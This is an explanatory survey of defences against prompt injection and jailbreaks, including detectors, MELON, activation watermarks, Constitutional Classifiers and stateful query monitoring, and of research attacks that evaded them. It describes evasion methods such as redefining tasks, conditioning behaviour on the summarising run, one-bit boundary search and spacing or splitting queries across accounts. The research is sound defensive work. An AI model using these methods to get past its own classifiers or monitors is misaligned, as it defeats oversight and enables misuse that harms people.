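With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search evaded three of the detectors in 90% to 94% of scenarios and PIGuard in 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine workplace messages and presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. A detector strict enough to block them would also block many legitimate messages.

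Some of the detectors blocked too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks without a detector but only 39% with PIGuard or Protect AI, so PIGuard's lower attack success rate may be partly due to overblocking. With PromptGuard, the model still completed 72% of the tasks, but the success rate of even the fixed attack fell only from 30% to 26%. *AlignSentinel* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, also found that PromptGuard missed almost all direct prompt injections. Because detectors are easy to add, Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

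### Data Sentinel's hidden key

Data Sentinel tests each piece of text on a separate detector model before the main model uses it. Data Sentinel instructs the detector to repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows. Suppose the key is "heron". If the text is an ordinary restaurant review, the detector replies "heron" and the text passes. If the text contains an instruction to do something else, the detector may follow it and leave out the key, and Data Sentinel then blocks the text. The developers trained the detector to be especially sensitive to injected instructions, and reported that it missed almost no attacks.

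Nasr and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning attacker against Data Sentinel to make a model switch tasks, for example from judging whether a text is positive to judging whether it is spam. The attacker found an attack that redefined the task so that the old one became part of the new one, instead of telling the model to abandon it. Data Sentinel's detector model still repeated the key, so the attack evaded detection every time. The main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence.

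Training this attacker required the secret key, which an outsider wouldn't have, because the training score included how readily the detector model produced that key. But the finished attack didn't contain the key and let the detector model repeat whichever one it received. An attacker with a similar detector model could probably have trained the attack with a key of their own.

### MELON's second run

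MELON runs the assistant twice. Suppose a user asks for the date of a meeting, and the email with the answer also contains a hidden instruction to delete a file. In the first run, the assistant reads the email and deletes the file. For the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with one to summarise what the tools returned. If the assistant tries to delete the file again, the instruction probably came from the email, because a summary doesn't require deleting anything. MELON then flags the email.

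On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded on 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON's design. By trial and error, it found texts that triggered the attacker's action only when the user's real request was present. When Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of MELON's paper and code, it soon found texts that told the assistant to behave differently when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points.

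MELON was more of an obstacle to human attackers. In the competition's MELON challenge, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% without the defence to 0.4% with it. Against GPT-5 with little reasoning, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Participants still found 69 successful attacks on MELON in total.

*MINE* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested MELON on question answering with two injections per document. MELON kept successful attacks rare only by discarding the document, and accuracy fell below 10%.

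### Secret designs and replaceable keys

MELON's published design describes the second run, so attackers can read about it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should instead rely on a secret that stays hidden after the design is published, such as a replaceable key.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, built a detector around such a key. It works in three steps:

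1. The provider uses the key to draw a random direction w, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations in one of the model's layers.
2. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations h point towards w when a reply breaks the rules and away from it when a reply is harmless. The training also keeps the model's output close to that of the original.
3. When the model is in use, the detector computes the cosine similarity between h and w for each token, (h · w) / (|h| × |w|), which ranges from −1 to 1. It flags the reply if the weighted average exceeds a threshold.

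An attacker who knows all this can build a copy of the system with a different key and look for prompts that get past the copy's detector. But two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.016 when d is 4,000, so avoiding one direction usually helps little in avoiding another.

Aremu and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, setting every detector to flag 1% of harmless replies. When the attacker had practised on a copy with the wrong key, 37% of the harmful replies escaped detection. All of them escaped when the copy had the right key, because the attacker kept only prompts that had worked. The three detectors without keys missed between 79% and 93% of harmful replies. The one that missed 93% used the same training data and layers as the watermark, so the key probably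 accounts for most of the difference between those two.

Developing prompts against several keys at once didn't help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts got past four detectors with different keys, and 6 of those 16 also got past a fifth, about the same rate as for prompts developed against a single key. Some harmful replies seem to produce only a weak signal whatever the key.

However, the watermark detector missed between 34% and 68% of harmful replies even when the attack did not take the monitor into account. Replacing the key also means fine-tuning the model again. The researchers assumed that the attacker never learns what the detector decided, which is realistic for a monitor that silently records misuse. They did not test a system that blocks replies, which would give the attacker decision feedback.

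Changing a detector's key helps only if it stops attacks developed against the old one. Data Sentinel also had a replaceable key, but the attack on Data Sentinel did not depend on which key the detector used.

### How realistic the attackers were

The twelve tests gave attackers different kinds of feedback. Against Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, Meta-SecAlign and MELON, the search used written replies and a record of the assistant's actions. Against the four detectors, the search also used confidence scores. In the tests of RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker's score used the probability of a chosen text, which many commercial services no longer reveal. The results for these four defences are therefore weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do.

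The search could also try hundreds of texts on the same assistant with the same user request, unlike many real injection attackers, who never see the victim's replies.

The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so much of the large query budget added little. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median attack took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

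People did better than the search on the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attempted. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But many people attempted each combination, and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

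The results cannot be used to rank all twelve defences, because the tests used different benchmarks. The researchers also left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection cannot add an action to a finished plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. But such systems suit only some tasks, because an assistant often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

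### Later tests and a stronger trained defence

Later attacks on Meta-SecAlign had very different success rates. A reinforcement-learning method in *Learning to Inject* (2026) succeeded 21.88% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter version. *PISmith* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning, averaged 87% with one attempt and 100% with ten on the 8-billion-parameter version, whereas PAIR and TAP reached only 16% and 11%. A developer who had tested the smaller model only with PAIR and TAP would have thought it fairly safe.

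*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested several defences on a model with 4 billion parameters and compared the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%.

Chen and colleagues accept the result of the re-test, and write in the current version of the Meta-SecAlign paper that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. Some of them then worked on *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which trained a successor on attacks optimised against it during training. For each training example, PAIR tried up to 240 times to find an injection that worked on the current version of the model. *SecAlign* had suggested this kind of training in 2024, and Nasr and colleagues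 had pointed out that only this kind gave image classifiers meaningful robustness.

The researchers also changed what the model learns from each example. Meta-SecAlign's training increases a margin

m = β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))],

where A is the answer that follows the user, B is the answer that follows the injection, p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the undefended model, and β is 0.1. Both models see the injected text. Since the undefended model often follows injections, comparing the new model with it holds back the training. SecPO instead calculates p₀ from the same text without the injection.

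Suppose the undefended model is 1,000 times as likely to produce B as A when the injection is present, and 1,000 times as likely to produce A as B when it is absent. The new calculation lowers the margin, m, by 0.1 × 2 × ln(1,000), or about 1.4. An example's influence on training is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). When the old margin is 3, this factor is 0.05 under the old method and 0.17 under the new one. Examples in which the injection had a strong effect therefore continue to influence training.

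Chen and colleagues ran the search attack from the 2025 re-test on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with the original budget of 800 attempts. It succeeded on 81.3% of AgentDojo scenarios against the undefended model, 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign's training and 8.8% after SecPO's. The model remained about as good at harmless tasks. In a separate test of injected instructions, using stronger attacks in training alone reduced the search's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new calculation reduced it to 13.3%.

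This is the best evidence so far that training can protect a model from adaptive injections, but all these attacks were automated, and human attackers had done better than automated search in 2025. The defence also assumes that the assistant can always distinguish trusted from untrusted text. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. For example, an instruction in a project's README file got the model to write and run insecure code while fixing an unrelated problem. The researchers do not consider prompt injection solved.

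Adaptive attacks also succeed against leading closed models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model it tested, but attacks written by another copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% of the time with the full budget.

Ordinary program code can enforce some rules more reliably than a model can. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from AI assistants. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter needs a precise rule for what to block, which is much easier to write for a known password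 than for harmful advice.

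## Constitutional Classifiers: a production safeguard that returns only blocked or allowed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses trained detectors called Constitutional Classifiers to tell dangerous chemistry advice from help with chemistry homework, because no simple rule in code can do so. The classifiers run on Anthropic's servers and give an attacker only decision feedback (blocked or allowed). The main model may still refuse a request that the classifiers allow, and its replies give the attacker text feedback.

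Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks that would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An untrained person would need correct answers to many questions in a row and could not check them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little use.

### From written rules to a trained detector

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories help keep the classifiers from blocking harmless messages on related subjects.

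A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add harmless messages from contractors. If a new kind of misuse appears, they can change the list of categories and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

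They use this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the reply as the main model generates it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, generation stops.

Each training example has one label for the whole reply, y, which is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The output classifier has to predict this label before the reply is complete, so training adds up a penalty over all tokens:

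−Σₜ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)],

where pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. As training proceeds, the highest estimate so far gradually replaces pₜ, because the system cannot undo a decision to stop. Suppose the estimates for a harmless three-token reply are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The penalty is 1.53 with the plain estimates and 2.51 with the running maximum (0.1, 0.7, 0.7), so the second version penalises the false alarm more heavily.

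### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and described the system's architecture to participants. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of the 113 jailbreaks they reported got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six.

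The prototype was far too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Many of the best attacks exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Participants made their questions sound harmless, or asked for very long replies that happened to cover points on the grader's list. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply.

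An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. It raised refusals by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic then let the public attack this kind of system for a week in February 2025, challenging them to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All of them passed the first question, and four passed all eight, each in the last two days.

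One of the four used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline one, which had to be changed for some questions and needed parts of the answer to the last question. The other two did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. The four received $55,000 in total. Successful techniques included role-play, encodings and replacing telltale words with harmless-looking ones.

Two features of the test made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether a reply was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers. But a week-long contest with modest prizes does not show what a well-funded group could do in a year.

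### The 2026 redesign

Further testing exposed a weakness in screening messages and replies separately. Suppose a reader persuades the library's chatbot to call the murderer "the soup". A detector that checks only the reply would treat it as a harmless remark about soup. Other attackers split a forbidden request into pieces and scattered them through a long, innocent document. US and British government testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised the exchange, which led Anthropic to rethink the design of its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw.

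Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The new classifier made the disguises easier to spot but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a cheaper first stage that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so this stage can be less accurate.

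In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's own activations. For each token, it computes

z = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations and training sets w and b. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. The main model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The system averages z over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm.

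If the probe's score is too high, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

For example, if the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8, and a system with a threshold of 0 would allow the exchange. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

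Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges to the second stage, and the complete system flagged about 50. The table compares the designs. A high-risk jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the old design |
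|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The new classifiers clearly save a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they use roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' implementation of the old design, the drop is only about a third.

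The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on few successful attacks. If the first and final designs in the table were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the final design's favour about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between tests. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty participants also found none for the two-stage design without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

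### An automated attack using only decisions

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack, described by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, used one bit of information per query: whether the classifier had flagged the exchange. It needed no scores, gradients or earlier jailbreaks.

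UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an attack that took about 660,000 queries and $330. The query count is more than twice the number of chats in the 2025 public test, but about a quarter of the median query count for the 2018 label-only attack on ImageNet pictures. The researchers graded answers to new questions about biological misuse by how many specific technical details they contained. The attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with additional basic prompting. A similar attack on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries and $210, and its average score was 75.6%.

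These prices do not include the cost of developing the attack, which took months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The attack defeated only the classifier, so the team also used a jailbreak found by a person to stop the main model from refusing. UK AISI considers that kind of jailbreak much easier to develop.

The test accounts were also exempt from bans. The search triggered many blocks, which would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. An outsider would therefore need a way to keep sending queries, which could cost far more than $330. The result shows that one-bit feedback can be enough to break a strong classifier, but not that any customer could do so for the price of the queries alone.

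UK AISI told both companies about the attack before publication, and both developed countermeasures. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal one. UK AISI withheld some details of the algorithm and released no code or attack strings. It expects that better classifiers alone may not stop such attacks, and also recommends monitoring patterns across many queries.

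### Production safeguards in late 2026

By mid-2026 Anthropic was using classifiers against hacking as well as weapons, and had changed how it handled flagged requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a system that passes these requests to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer but without the stronger model's abilities. At launch in June, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

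Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, after a jailbreak of the model prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure applies to one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones.

The classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, to catch attacks they might otherwise miss. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5's hacking safeguards than for earlier models. The safeguards affected biologists more, because at launch the system sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier cut these diversions by about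 85%. In August, the system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research in biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same. “Critical” is the top level of a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, so these findings do not rule out less serious ones.

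In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared the company's own automated attack system with bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The company does not give absolute scores or state what feedback its system received, so the result does not show how well an outsider would do. But it does mean that failed human attacks are now weak evidence that automated attacks would fail.

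Independent evidence on the newest models is limited. Timm and colleagues tested known techniques on Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI, which had broken the safeguards of every model it had tested, reportedly did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time that has happened with an Anthropic model. Other outside evaluators did help test Mythos 5.1.

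A classifier also protects only the traffic it screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on chats with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August.

Anthropic has since added another check, which runs after each reply. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assessed whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier can make mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with it, not the share of all misuse caught. A check meant for reviewers need not block anything, so it can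 avoid giving the attacker even one bit of feedback.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same division. The public gets Fable, with strong safeguards for biology and hacking, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

### Time, money and skill

The classifiers are most effective against people who have little skill and need many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a weapon that takes several steps to make. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting ten detailed answers is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker can retry or make do with a partial answer, so the true protection may be much weaker. An expert would also need fewer answers.

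Skilled jailbreakers need days or weeks of work. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks against the old design. The only universal jailbreak found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the only high-risk jailbreak found against the final design took 30 hours. A hobbyist could spend that long. A well-funded team can automate the search, but it has to develop the method and keep its accounts open.

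Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it with less skill and effort. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore gives separate ratings for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique and how much it helps them. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work and stays confidential gets the lowest discoverability rating, while one that is already public gets the highest. Once others can copy a jailbreak, how long the classifiers delay them depends on how quickly the provider notices and blocks it.

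## Stateful detection: watching a user's whole series of queries

A provider can also try to catch an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak. An attacker without the model's weights can't test variations in private and has to send each one to the provider, and the variations tend to resemble one another. For example, estimating a slope by finite differences requires sending pairs of almost identical images. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to find series of similar queries. The 660,000-query attack on Constitutional Classifiers led UK AISI to recommend such monitoring.

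### Comparing a picture with the same user's earlier ones

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. The detector keeps a history of each user's recent pictures. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, and is trained to give a picture and its rotated or brightened copy similar lists. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would be easy to evade, because even a slight rotation changes most pixel values. The detector compares each new picture's list with the earlier ones and averages the distances to the 50 closest. If the average is below a threshold, the provider closes the account and the attacker has to open another.

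They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures if a user sent them in random order. Two label-only attacks still succeeded every time, but used up many accounts. The Boundary Attack triggered an average of 288 detections per adversarial example, and the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues triggered 6,377. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures, so it cannot flag an account before the 51st query. The Boundary Attack averaged about 14,700 queries, or 288 batches of 51, so the detector flagged nearly every account as early as it could.

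An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise each picture before sending it, for example by changing its brightness, and hope that the label stays the same. The best disguise, produced by a network trained for this, cut the number of detections in the attack by Ilyas and colleagues to 97, with a 76% success rate. The attacker could also wait for old queries to expire before each detection, but if the provider kept queries for 100 hours, 97 waits would take more than a year.

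### Blacklight: fingerprints compared across all users

Closing accounts does little if new ones are cheap. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers could open as many as they liked, so their detector compares each picture with those from every user. To do this quickly, it reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
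2. Slide a window along the picture, 20 values wide for small pictures, and compute a hash at each position. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. Sort the hashes and keep 50 from the top of the list.
4. Flag the picture if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any single earlier picture.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and 3,053 window positions. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so on average it changes about 0.33 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint (50 × 20 / 3,053). Unrelated images share very few hashes. Blacklight also mixes a secret number into every hash, so an outsider cannot predict which 50 it will keep.

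Blacklight rejects flagged queries but leaves the account open. It detected four of the five attacks tested within two to seven queries on average, and the fifth, the Boundary Attack, within 19 to 48. None succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight clears its stored fingerprints about once a day. An attacker could continue after each reset, but the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would have taken about three years this way.

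### A threshold and its false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million harmless pictures a day, and one attacker sends 2,000. Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate below 0.1% with a threshold of 25 matches and 0.74% with a threshold of 15. The table takes the first rate as exactly 0.1%, and the last column assumes that false alarms are independent:

| Threshold | Harmless pictures flagged per day | Chance that a user with 100 harmless pictures gets at least one flag |
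|---|---|---|
| 25 matches | 1,000 | 10% |
| 15 matches | 7,400 | 52% |

Even if the detector flagged all of the attacker's pictures, a third of all flags would be false at the higher threshold and nearly four-fifths at the lower one. But the lower threshold is better at catching attacks that make larger changes. When Li and colleagues let the Boundary Attack make changes three times as large as usual, Blacklight detected it 75% of the time with a threshold of 25 and 100% with a threshold of 15.

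An honest user loses one answer when a picture is rejected, but a ban could make more than half of the users in the last row lose their accounts. Real services may also have more false alarms than these tests did, because two people who upload the same popular picture produce identical fingerprints, and research collections contain few such repeats. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rates of a broad class of these detectors, so better tuning cannot remove the trade-off entirely.

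### Attacks adapted to the detector

A rejection gives the attacker decision feedback about the detector, because it shows that a query was too close to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six attacks to use this feedback to keep their queries far enough apart. The table shows four of them against Blacklight on ImageNet. The query counts are averages over successful attacks:

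| Attack | Success before | Success after | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies, with scores | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack, with scores | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump, labels only | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack, labels only | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

Feng and colleagues also tested two other detectors that reject queries. On every dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Making Blacklight stricter on CIFAR-10 raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost $1 to $18.

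Ordinary attacks, with no adaptation, beat the 2019 detector, which bans accounts. The researchers switched accounts after each ban and needed between 2 and 21 accounts per adversarial example. Some of these attacks were untargeted and therefore easier than those in the original test, but attacks had also become much faster.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a newer detector and reports that the adapted attack beat it only by adding substantial noise. An image with that much noise would look wrong to a person, but it might get past an automatic filter whose decisions nobody checks.

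### Why a flagged query costs more than an unflagged one

Even without comparing queries, a provider can count how often each user submits something forbidden. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is therefore a poor measure of an attack's cost. They use

cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_f),

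where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_f is the extra cost of one that the filter classifies as forbidden, which may get the account suspended. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that c_f was 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀.

At least half of the queries in each label-only attack examined were flagged, rising to 84% for the Boundary Attack. Many of these attacks locate the decision boundary by binary search, which repeatedly queries the forbidden side. A binary search takes about ten queries to find the boundary among 1,000 positions, and perhaps five of them get flagged. Approaching in small steps from the permitted side may take hundreds of queries, but only the last one gets flagged.

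Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks along these lines and tried one on a commercial detector of nude images. The new version took more queries than the original (311 instead of 225), but fewer were flagged (79 instead of 172). Meta's rules imposed a one-day restriction after seven violations. An attacker who switched accounts at that point would need about 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the new one.

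A redesigned HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a third to almost a half but needed at least 350 times as many queries in total. These queries form a long series of nearly identical permitted pictures, which is the pattern Blacklight is designed to detect. A provider that both counts violations and compares queries therefore makes it harder for an attacker to avoid one check without triggering the other.

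### Why text is harder to compare

Two prompts can pursue the same goal without sharing any important words. In the toy example with the forbidden word "blue", PAIR asked about the sky, then the rainbow, then the largest animal. A fingerprint of the characters would not connect these questions. A detector can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but a question about whales may still be far from one about rainbows. PAIR also gives a detector few queries to compare, because a full run takes at most 90 and most successes take fewer. Best-of-N should be much easier to notice because it sends thousands of scrambled copies of one request.

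*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of refused requests and describes them as a strong sign that someone is refining a jailbreak. But honest users also rephrase, especially after a mistaken refusal. A biologist who kept rewording a question that Fable 5's safeguards had diverted would have produced a similar series of queries.

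An attacker can also split a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless and combine the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures this using questions that a weak model gets wrong, a safety-trained model refuses and a strong model without those restrictions can answer. Only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 generated candidates passed every filter. In the attack, a weak open model writes the smaller questions, a strong model answers them, and the weak model works out the final answer.

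With GPT-5 as the strong model, asking the multiple-choice questions directly produced the right answer only 1.3% of the time, mostly because the model refused. PAIR reached 13.3%, and the best version of the splitting attack reached 50.6%. The weak model alone did about as well as random guessing.

The researchers then tested how well detectors could tell split harmful questions from split harmless ones. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, judging one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89.

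Looking at a user's last few dozen prompts worked only if many of them were harmful. An attacker could ask harmless questions until the revealing prompts were no longer among them. Brown and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. Adding harmless questions still increased false positives considerably, and the method requires the provider to trace every query to one user.

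### Looking across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) drops the requirement that all queries come from one user. Its monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few requests reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

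In tests on hacking exercises split among several AI agents, the monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than one that examined each conversation separately. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. The simulated traffic had up to 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor's advantage narrowed as the proportion of harmless traffic grew, and a large provider would have a far higher proportion.

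Better clustering also cannot distinguish an attack from harmless use when the requests are identical. Three accounts may each ask for one part of a program because one attacker plans to combine the parts, or because three unrelated people each need one. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies against attackers whose accounts the provider could not link. None stopped the attacks while also meeting the study's limits on false alarms, which included blocking at most 1% of similar harmless requests.

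### What providers disclose about bans and monitoring

Providers have published the most detail about campaigns to copy their models by collecting replies. Khilar (2026) compiles several of these disclosures in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*. One provider reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A later campaign relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or only about 55 per account. Rate limits encourage attackers to spread requests this way, since an attacker who reaches the limit on one account can move to the next. Each account's history then contains little evidence of the campaign.

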